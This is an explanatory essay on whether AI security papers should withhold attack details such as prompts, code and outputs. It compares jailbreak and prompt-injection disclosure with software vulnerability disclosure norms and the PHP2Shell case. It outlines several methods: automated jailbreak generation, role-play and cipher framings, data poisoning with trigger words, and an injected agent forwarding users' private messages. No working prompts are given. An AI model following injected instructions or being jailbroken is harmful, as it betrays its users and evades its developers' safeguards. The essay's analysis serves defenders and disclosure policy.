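# Does withholding attack details in AI security papers help or hinder defenders?

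## What can an attack paper leave out, and which defenders does that affect?

An attack paper is a publication that reports a way to make an AI system break its rules, leak data or act for an attacker. Researchers usually write one to get the weakness fixed, but readers can also learn from it how to carry out the attack. Some authors therefore withhold (or redact) something the attack needs, which may be the prompts (the text the attacker sends to the model), the code or a step of the method, while others publish everything.

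Withholding attack details helps only if defenders can manage without them better than attackers can. Defenders include the company that built the model, its competitors, firms that put the model into their own products, academics who design defences, outside evaluators and governments. Leaving out a detail that one of these groups doesn't need can make the paper useless to another.

### The attacks and how authors score them

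Most of what follows concerns four kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests that its developer's training or filters were meant to block. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, and sometimes across models. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. It might, for example, forward the user's private messages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. Training-data extraction gets a model to reproduce text from its training data, which can include people's email addresses and phone numbers. In data poisoning, the attacker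 plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when its input contains a chosen trigger word.

Authors mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests on which the attack works, according to a judge specified in the paper. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule or another AI model. If researchers try a jailbreak on 200 harmful requests and the judge marks 50 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 25%.

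Even a heavily redacted paper can report an attack success rate, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this number often means little by itself. Suppose a single attempt at a request has a 1% chance of working. If the researchers make 392 attempts and count the request as a success when any one of them works, the chance of success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. They took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one method had that many attempts per request and its rival had one. The measured rate also depends on the errors of the judge that decides whether an attempt worked. In another of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

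Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined the 160 test requests behind an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request, without any jailbreak, to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times at a high randomness setting and got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Many of the "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues could see this because the earlier study's requests were public. They add that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the released code often doesn't include the calculation.

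### The layers of detail

An attack paper can publish or withhold at least seven things:

1. that a flaw exists
2. which systems it affects
3. the class of method (role-play, for instance, or putting the request into a cipher)
4. the full algorithm
5. the code
6. the prompts that worked
7. the harmful outputs that the model produced

The list runs roughly from what helps an attacker least to what helps most, but a paper can leave things out in any order, and it can leave out only part of a layer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models whose weights anyone can download. It gives the models' names, an overall grade for each and the average success rate of each class of attack. It reports that role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, but not which role-plays were used or how each model fared against that class.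 Maple, Yucel and colleagues withhold the prompts and code partly to avoid arming attackers. They withhold the finer results for each model because they cannot yet calculate proper margins of error for those results.

Publishing the scoring procedure gives an attacker very little, and the success rate is hard to interpret without it. Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and error rates but still withhold the prompts and models that make up their automated judge, because a developer could tune a system to score well with that judge without making it safer.

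How much a layer reveals depends on the attack. When someone writes a jailbreak by hand, the prompt is more or less the whole attack. But Vassilev and colleagues describe automated set-ups in which one model writes candidate jailbreaks, a second model receives them and a judge scores the answers, with no human needed to refine anything. If the code for such a set-up is public, withholding the prompts it found protects little, because anyone can run it again and get new ones. Naming a class of method reveals nothing new if it is already common knowledge, which is why *ADVERSA* (2026) names the framings that worked, though it withholds the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of its test objectives.

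### How developers fix a model

What a defender needs from a paper depends on what a repair involves. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) gives the usual software definition of a fix, which is a patch that removes the vulnerable code or the retirement of the vulnerable system. A mitigation reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerability in place.

By that standard, developers of AI models mostly mitigate. A jailbroken model's behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers set by training, so there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to delete. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposes the looser word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

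Developers have two main options. They can retrain the model, for example on attack prompts paired with refusals, in the hope that it learns to refuse similar prompts too. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a filter, also called a classifier, which is a second AI model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. After someone reported a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Anthropic trained an improved filter to target the reported behaviour. Changing a filter takes some work. When Anthropic wanted Fable 5's biology filter to let more harmless research through, its staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's list of rules. They then made new training data from the rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

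Filters also add computing costs and block some harmless requests. An early version of Anthropic's raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, though its successor refuses far fewer. Anthropic also sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Widening that margin stops more attacks but annoys more customers. A software patch may slow a program down, but turning away legitimate users is seldom part of how it works.

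Prompt injection is even harder to fix. In SQL injection, the older attack it is named after, an attacker enters database commands through a form field, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. But language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy of that sort. Developers of models with downloadable weights also can't update the copies that other people already have.

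People in the field disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Google has said that fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, because blocking a reported jailbreak and its close variants is a much smaller job than building a model that resists unreported ones.

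### What each defender needs

A developer who wants to train a filter against a jailbreak needs examples of it, and preferably a way to generate more. If a paper reports only that the jailbreak exists, the developer has to rediscover it. When an attack transfers between models, competing developers need the same material and a warning that the attack transfers.

Evaluators also want to withhold some attack prompts even from developers, because if a developer trains on every known prompt, nobody can tell whether the model has become more robust or has only learned those prompts. Maple and colleagues would tell developers the general mechanism of a failure but withhold the benchmark's own prompts. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, promises developers specific, reproducible examples in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but reserves the right to withhold some attack strings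 so that its staff can later verify the fix. Transluce's approach looks better for repairing a particular flaw, since it gives the developer examples to train on and still allows a fair test.

Academic defence researchers need the attack algorithm, because they have to attack a new defence to test it. Ideally they use an adaptive attack, which is designed against that specific defence. Old prompts are a poor substitute, because a defence can stop all of them and still fail against a slightly altered version. Having the code also means researchers don't have to guess settings that the text leaves out.

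Deployers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, usually cannot retrain it. They need to know whether they are exposed and what to switch off. Vassilev and colleagues advise them to assume that attacks will succeed and design accordingly, for instance by limiting what a model that reads untrusted web pages may do. A deployer can act on that advice knowing only the class of attack and the systems it affects. Deployers who have customised a model are an exception, because they need a working test. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, pointed out in an older brief that a flaw may be present in one customer's version but not another's, and that defenders often cannot tell without trying the exploit.

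A government has to judge how severe a flaw is. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help, for example, rates them on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. A success rate doesn't measure any of these. Judging how far a jailbreak takes an attacker requires an expert to look at the outputs, because outputs that only a specialist could sort into good and bad are much less useful to an attacker. Publishing a technique in full also raises the severity of the flaw, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the top score. Some governments also run attacks themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists the UK and US government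 AI institutes among the outside parties that test models before release, and for that work they need what an evaluator needs.

Set against the layers, the needs come out roughly like this:

| Layer | Developers | Academics and evaluators | Deployers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Needed, but only a start | Points to a gap in defences | Needed | Needed |
| Systems affected | Needed, especially by competitors | Needed to choose a test model | The main thing they need | Needed to estimate how many people are exposed |
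| Class of method | Narrows the search | Shows which defences to test | Usually enough to restrict risky uses | Hints at how easily others could find it |
| Full algorithm | Lets them generate training examples | Needed for adaptive attacks | Rarely needed | Needed to judge the effort an attack takes |
| Code | Saves time | Needed for fair comparisons | Useful for testing a customised model | Useful to institutes that run tests |
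| Working prompts | Raw material for a filter | Good for checking the paper, weak as a test of new defences | Useful for testing a customised model | Useful for checking breadth |
| Harmful outputs | Useful for filters that read outputs | Needed to check the judge | Not needed | Needed, through experts, to judge the gain to attackers |

A paper that includes no detail beyond the class of method gives most deployers nearly everything they can use, but leaves academics with almost nothing to run. Developers and governments fall in between, though they have an advantage the table does not show, because authors know who they are and can send them the rest privately. Authors can't do this for researchers they don't yet know about, such as a doctoral student who will start work on a defence next year.

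### Who hears of a flaw, and when

Besides deciding how much to redact, authors choose whom to tell first and how long to wait before publishing. They describe these choices in terms borrowed from software security. Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw to everyone as early as possible. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the responsible developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The time during which the details stay private is called the embargo. Under non-disclosure, the finder keeps the details private indefinitely, telling nobody or only people bound by contract to silence.

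The last two can look the same from outside, since the public sees nothing for a while in both cases, but an embargo has an end date. For security flaws in publicly available systems, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after notifying the developer to disclose them, unless the two agree on longer and the developer is making a real effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast embargoes of this kind with the contracts that researchers must sign to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's contract forbids participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent.

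Authors can combine any of these with redaction. For example, a team might wait out an embargo and then publish without ever releasing the prompts. Transluce allows this when the details would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially for models that nobody can patch. An embargo also presupposes that a fix is coming. Transluce applies its 60-day limit to flaws with a feasible, specific remedy and decides the rest case by case. One factor it considers is whether the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem that no developer could mitigate soon.

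## What did publishing software flaws do to attacks and to fixes?

Deadlines like Transluce's come from software security, where people have argued since the late 1980s over how much to publish about a flaw. A few researchers have counted the attacks and patches that followed publication.

### How the norms formed

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, knocked out thousands of computers on the internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took reports of flaws, passed them to software vendors and published an advisory, usually once a patch existed. Many system administrators found the advisories too slow and too vague. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing flaws in detail and posting exploit code (programs that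 use a flaw to break in). In 2002 Len Rose set up another list, Full Disclosure, for people who thought Bugtraq's moderators held too much back.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended publishing software flaws in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued mainly that vendors have too little incentive to fix flaws that remain unpublished. When attackers exploit a flaw, the vendor's customers suffer most of the harm, so the vendor treats an unpublished flaw as a public-relations problem and puts off fixing it. Schneier also describes an earlier period in which researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details. By his account, vendors dismissed those flaws as "theoretical" and started fixing them only once researchers published the details.

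Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued the opposite in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Several worms had spread that year through flaws that researchers had already made public, and Culp blamed the researchers for giving the worms' writers a blueprint. He argued that administrators didn't need the blueprint, just as someone with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin. The worms are weaker evidence for his case than they seem, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red, the best known of them, about a month before it appeared. Code Red spread because so many people hadn't installed the patch.

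Many researchers settled on a compromise, which was coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline. CERT/CC itself adopted a 45-day limit in 2000.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, chose to publish flaws 90 days after reporting them to the vendor. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the publication date. Project Zero (2019) reports that they did this for over a decade, that many fixes took more than six months and that some flaws were never fixed.

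By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline on 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them before users could get a patch, so it puts compliance at 95.5%. That figure is slightly generous, because since February 2015 the team has given vendors who are nearly finished another 14 days and counted them as on time. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the extra 14 days.

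More recent fix times look worse. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* gives fix times for 37 flaws the team reported between June and December 2025. Thirteen took more than 90 days to fix, though nine of those were fixed within the extra two weeks. The slowest took 201 days.

It is hard to say how much of the speed comes from the deadline. Project Zero mentions one vendor whose response time improved by 40% over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. But vendors may have been getting faster anyway, and the team has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. It also acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports ahead of those reported by others. To the extent that they do, the compliance figures overstate how much deadlines improve security as a whole.

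Another complaint concerns who sets the deadline. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google gains when its researchers damage confidence in competitors' products, so the team has to hold Google to the same standard. Google's own record is no better. In early November 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* listed six flaws from that year that had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of them were in Google's Android and Pixel products.

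Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws an attacker needs to chain together. The team says that turning such a report into a working attack takes a lot of further research, and that anyone capable of that research could probably find flaws on their own. It defends publishing sample exploit code in the same way, saying that less skilled attackers wait for flaws that take little work or for someone to leak a finished exploit.

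That argument depends on exploitation being difficult. The team's case for publishing details after a patch is stronger and holds even if exploitation is easy. Attackers compare the patched program with the old version to work out the flaw, which defenders seldom have time to do. Withholding the details at that stage therefore keeps them from most defenders but not from attackers. With the details, defenders can check that the fix works, look for signs of an attack and decide how urgently to patch.

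### Attacks after publication

Culp's claim that publication helps attackers is at least partly right. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders had released by full disclosure with flaws first reported privately. According to their summary for LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems watch a firm's network traffic and raise an alert when they recognise an attack.

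After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster from firm to firm and reached a larger share of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same as after limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had countermeasures in place earlier, so they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

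Their explanation is plausible, but they infer from the attackers' behaviour that countermeasures came faster. Attackers might also have moved on because they had already hit the firms they could. An intrusion detection system needs a rule describing an attack before it can raise an alert. Public details help its makers write that rule sooner, so some of the "earlier attacks" may only have been detected earlier.

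The same number of alerts can also reflect different amounts of harm. Each alert records an attempted attack, and an attempt in the first week reaches far more unpatched machines than one a year later.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) had studied the same question with honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* they compared attacks on flaws that were still secret, public without a patch, and public with a patch. On average, flaws with a patch drew the most attacks. Releasing a patch reduced attacks on flaws that were already public, but when the patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

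This supports Project Zero's point that a patch reveals the flaw. It also means that a vendor cannot avoid the spike by staying silent unless it also leaves the flaw unfixed.

Some attackers exploit flaws before anyone publishes them. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days. A few skilled attackers had been using the flaws against a few targets. After disclosure, many others joined in, and the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. Secrecy didn't protect the early victims, but it did protect a much larger number of people whom the skilled attackers had not targeted.

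### Patches after publication

Data also support Schneier's claim about vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure makes a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If the daily chance of a patch stayed constant, this would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that keep their code private.

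Publication speeds up both attackers and vendors, and whether a particular user gains depends on how quickly that user patches. In a made-up example, a flaw draws 10 attacks a day for 100 days under limited disclosure and 50 a day for 20 days under full disclosure, for a total of 1,000 either way. A firm that stays vulnerable for the first 30 days faces 300 attacks under limited disclosure and all 1,000 under full disclosure. To face fewer than 300 under full disclosure, it would have to patch the flaw in less than six days.

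A large technology company might manage that, particularly if publication also leads to an earlier patch, but a small firm with no security staff probably won't. Mitra and Ransbotham similarly warn in their LSE summary that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm from disclosure.

A disclosure deadline is meant to speed up the patch without speeding up attacks. If the vendor believes the finder's threat to publish, it patches in time and the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model in which a vendor left alone typically patches later than would be best for society, so an outside body can reduce the total harm by shortening the period of secrecy. The best period in such a model depends on how quickly attackers find the flaw on their own, which nobody can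 observe well.

### What these studies can't separate

Finders chose between full and limited disclosure, so flaws were not randomly assigned to either. Finders may have been more likely to go public when a vendor had ignored them or when the flaw was especially striking. An easily exploited flaw would attract early attacks however its finder released it. Researchers can adjust for severity scores and software type, but not for everything the finder knew.

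Attack counts also don't show what attackers knew beforehand. If a criminal group had been secretly using a flaw for months, publication may have deprived it of a valuable tool even as the count of attacks went up. Bilge and Dumitraș could identify such cases only because the attacks had left traces on computers with Symantec's software.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of redaction, because "full disclosure" in them combines the news that a flaw exists, the technical explanation, often the exploit code, and the early date. The results don't show how much of the acceleration came from each, so although a finder who publishes the explanation on the first day but withholds the code falls somewhere between the two groups, we can't tell where.

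### PHP2Shell

All of this evidence comes from a time when turning a hint into an exploit took skilled people days or weeks. In October 2026, the defenders of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had to assume it might take hours. They were about to fix two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody could show a way to exploit it, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation (2026), in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, calls the delay a "structural failure". On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported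 more lines of attack two weeks later. The foundation made the fix its top security priority, and patches came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

The developers put off fixing a flaw that looked theoretical, which fits Schneier's account. But a private demonstration was enough to get them to start work without anyone publishing the flaw, at least for a team that wanted to fix the problem and had the money to pay people to work on it full time.

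The embargo was hard to keep because so many organisations needed to know. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed Dusch, the engineer who handled much of the coordination. Dusch said that the PHP project ships source code, which Linux distributors and others then package for their users. These packagers and the large hosting companies needed the patch early, and firewall companies needed enough information to write blocking rules.

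At around 15:00 UTC on October 20, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) also lists an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an exploit tool and a short video. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team brought its release forward by a day. Even so, the software supplier Chainguard published patched packages more than six hours before everyone else, and anyone could have studied them to find the flaws.

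OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) has the best timing data. One of the security firm's honeypots received a request resembling an exploit at 21:57 UTC, about seven hours after the catalogue numbers began to circulate and 16 hours before the patch.

OffSeq's log can't establish that attackers went from hint to working exploit in seven hours, because its decoys only imitate a vulnerable server and so recorded attempts without showing whether any would have worked. The attempts also don't show whether AI helped to write them. Some attackers seem to have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the leak. Amazon also saw exploitation before the embargo ended, and *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that some highly skilled attackers had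 either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

The leak also shows how a partial, unplanned disclosure affects defenders. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed in order to act. The most popular advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped with only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary workaround that the official advisory put first. Dusch checked several of the exploits in circulation and found that they worked only on specially modified installations. Some organisations shut their websites down as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). For about a day, administrators knew enough to be frightened but lacked reliable instructions, while at least a few attackers already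 had what they needed.

People still disagree about how bad the outcome was. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held, since the big hosting companies had patches in time and there was no initial wave of mass break-ins. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

Attackers still obtained password hashes and login secrets from a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs that they used AI agents. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. Part of the original fix was also incomplete. The PHP team corrected it in November, in a release that Arghire's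 *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as covering seven critical flaws.

### Shorter deadlines

Three weeks after the PHP release, Project Zero rewrote its rules. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives two AI-related reasons. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on a fix. Once a patch is out, they can also use it to develop an exploit so quickly that "zero patch-to-exploitation time is a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Dusch had said much the same about PHP, adding that attackers can work from the compiled program without the source code.

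Under Project Zero's old rules, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and the team then waited 30 days before publishing details so that users could install it. Silvanovich calls that wait meaningless now, and even harmful, because it gives people a false sense that the flaw is still secret. Under the new rules in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes on day 90 regardless of when or whether a patch appears. The limit drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The team can make exceptions to prevent widespread harm, but it has made only five in 12 years.

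For now, vendors who patch quickly get a longer period of secrecy after the patch than they did under the old rules, while those who patch on the last day get none. If a vendor patches on day 47, for example, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 77. This odd side effect will disappear as the limit falls.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadline for vendors from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting January 1, 2027. The company says its staff are seeing more cases in which different people find the same flaw, but it gives no figures. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, the same delay that Silvanovich has abandoned.

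That delay hurts only defenders if attackers can learn the flaw from the patch at once. The PHP case suggests the delay may still be worth something, because the flaws were hard to exploit even with the patch, and the expected surge in break-ins didn't come in the first days. A short delay probably still holds back less capable attackers, but by less each year.

Few vendors currently fix flaws as fast as these deadlines require. Of the 57 closed reports with times in Project Zero's 2026 list, only 19 took 30 days or less, and 36 took 60 or less. Those vendors had a 90-day limit, and some could surely have gone faster, but others had good reasons to be slow. The PHP fix changed 390 files and took 71 days, which would have missed both of Project Zero's coming limits. When consulted, vendors warned the team that some of them might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, or rush to fix minor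 flaws before worse ones. Project Zero is therefore lowering the limit in steps.

The number of flaws now being found makes defenders' work harder. Silvanovich's team finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The PHP security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and October. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helped attackers most when defenders had many flaws to deal with at once, and 2026 has been a very busy year for defenders.

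A deadline also works only if vendors expect the finder to keep to it. When Anthropic announced its shorter limits, it admitted that it was still withholding serious flaws that were past its existing 90-day deadline. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

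## Does the case for publishing software flaws apply to AI models?

AI researchers borrowed arguments from software security before anyone had checked whether they applied to AI models. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also appealed to software security, pointing out that researchers in that field often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

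Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had borrowed too freely from software security's norms on disclosure. They said publishing software flaws often helps security because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well have found a given one already. Mechanical locks lack most of these advantages. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

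Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that a benefit to defence from publishing AI research "cannot be assumed". They also argued tentatively that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. They counted only effects on security and left out the general benefits of open science.

They were thinking mostly of AI as a weapon, though, whereas attack papers are about AI as a target. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice over the telephone. That fraud exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product, which a company can at least try to fix. Their pessimism therefore doesn't automatically apply to attack papers, but the factors behind it are still the right ones to check.

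### What attackers would find anyway

Publishing a jailbreak gives attackers little if they would soon have found it or another just as good. Experts can find jailbreaks quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. It found more in every round of testing on the next model, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining only simple techniques that were already public.

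AISI's testers had help that a criminal wouldn't get. OpenAI let them read its exact policy wording, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and the filters' verdicts as they came in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an earlier collaboration in which the company also switched off the system that bans accounts. By the end of that work, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that an outsider would probably have been banned before finishing one.

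The effort needed to jailbreak a model also varies a great deal between models. *State of Jailbreaks*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, puts it at about 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and about five hours for others. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. A working jailbreak for the best-defended model therefore saves an attacker much more work than one for a weakly defended model.

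Shevlane and Dafoe say publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For a complete jailbreak prompt, the zone runs from almost no skill, since anyone can paste text into a chat window, up to the skill needed to find such a prompt. As developers make their models harder to break, that upper limit rises and more people fall inside the zone, so publishing a full prompt probably does more harm now than it did in 2023. Publishing the method without the prompts raises the lower limit.

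Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that a rival team would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse, arguing that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Under their scheme, an author may consider whether attackers would discover a method by themselves, but not whether other academics would publish it.

### What each side can do with the details

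A jailbreak is not a serious attack on its own. OpenAI argues that useful hacking help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange soon has to work harder for worse results. Project Zero makes a similar argument about software exploits that chain several flaws together. The argument is much weaker for universal jailbreaks, which can be reused across exchanges. The best one OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 by automated search barely affected the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems, against 83.6% without the jailbreak.

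Defenders can't always turn knowledge of an attack into protection. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone design a bunker. Knowledge of jailbreaks is much easier to turn into protection, since developers can train filters on them. OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from AISI to measure and improve its monitoring. Some knowledge of defences also helps attackers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects the security of language models, cites some evidence that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has access to the model's guardrails.

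When a model runs on its developer's servers, only the developer can install a new filter on it. Shevlane and Dafoe expected large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to make discoveries without help. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, supports that expectation. A company that can search on that scale benefits less from a published jailbreak than a small developer or a university group does.

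### The dispute over fixes

The rest of the framework concerns whether a fix exists and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. Google and its critics disagree about whether one exists. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak private data, but not for jailbreaks as such. Google regards jailbreaks as "content-related issues" and asks people to report them through buttons in its products. It says this is because fixes need long-term effort, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

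Several recent cases support Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic trained an improved filter for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had it ready within 18 days of the US government's order restricting the model. However, the filter also interrupts routine coding work more often. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 originally solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks with all safeguards running, but none after further mitigations.

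OpenAI's fastest repair is weaker evidence. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. But the attack combined hijacking the AI with exploiting two ordinary software flaws, so repairing those flaws would have stopped it even if the model remained just as easy to hijack.

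Google's supporters can point to how hard AI models are to repair. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, and says software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Part of the difficulty, according to Zingg and colleagues, is that quick methods of retraining a model to remove a weakness are unreliable and sometimes only hide it better. A developer can be certain of removing it only by training the model again from scratch, which is far too expensive to do after every report. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that researchers have spent over a decade studying images subtly altered to fool image-recognition systems and have made little progress. It also notes that some software flaws have stayed unpatchable for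 years, so the difference between software and AI models isn't absolute.

The kind of fix that matters for a publication decision depends on what the paper gave attackers. A filter can block the prompts from a paper that only printed ten of them. But if the paper taught readers how to produce new prompts, they can write another batch after each fix, and the developer needs the broader robustness that Google has in mind.

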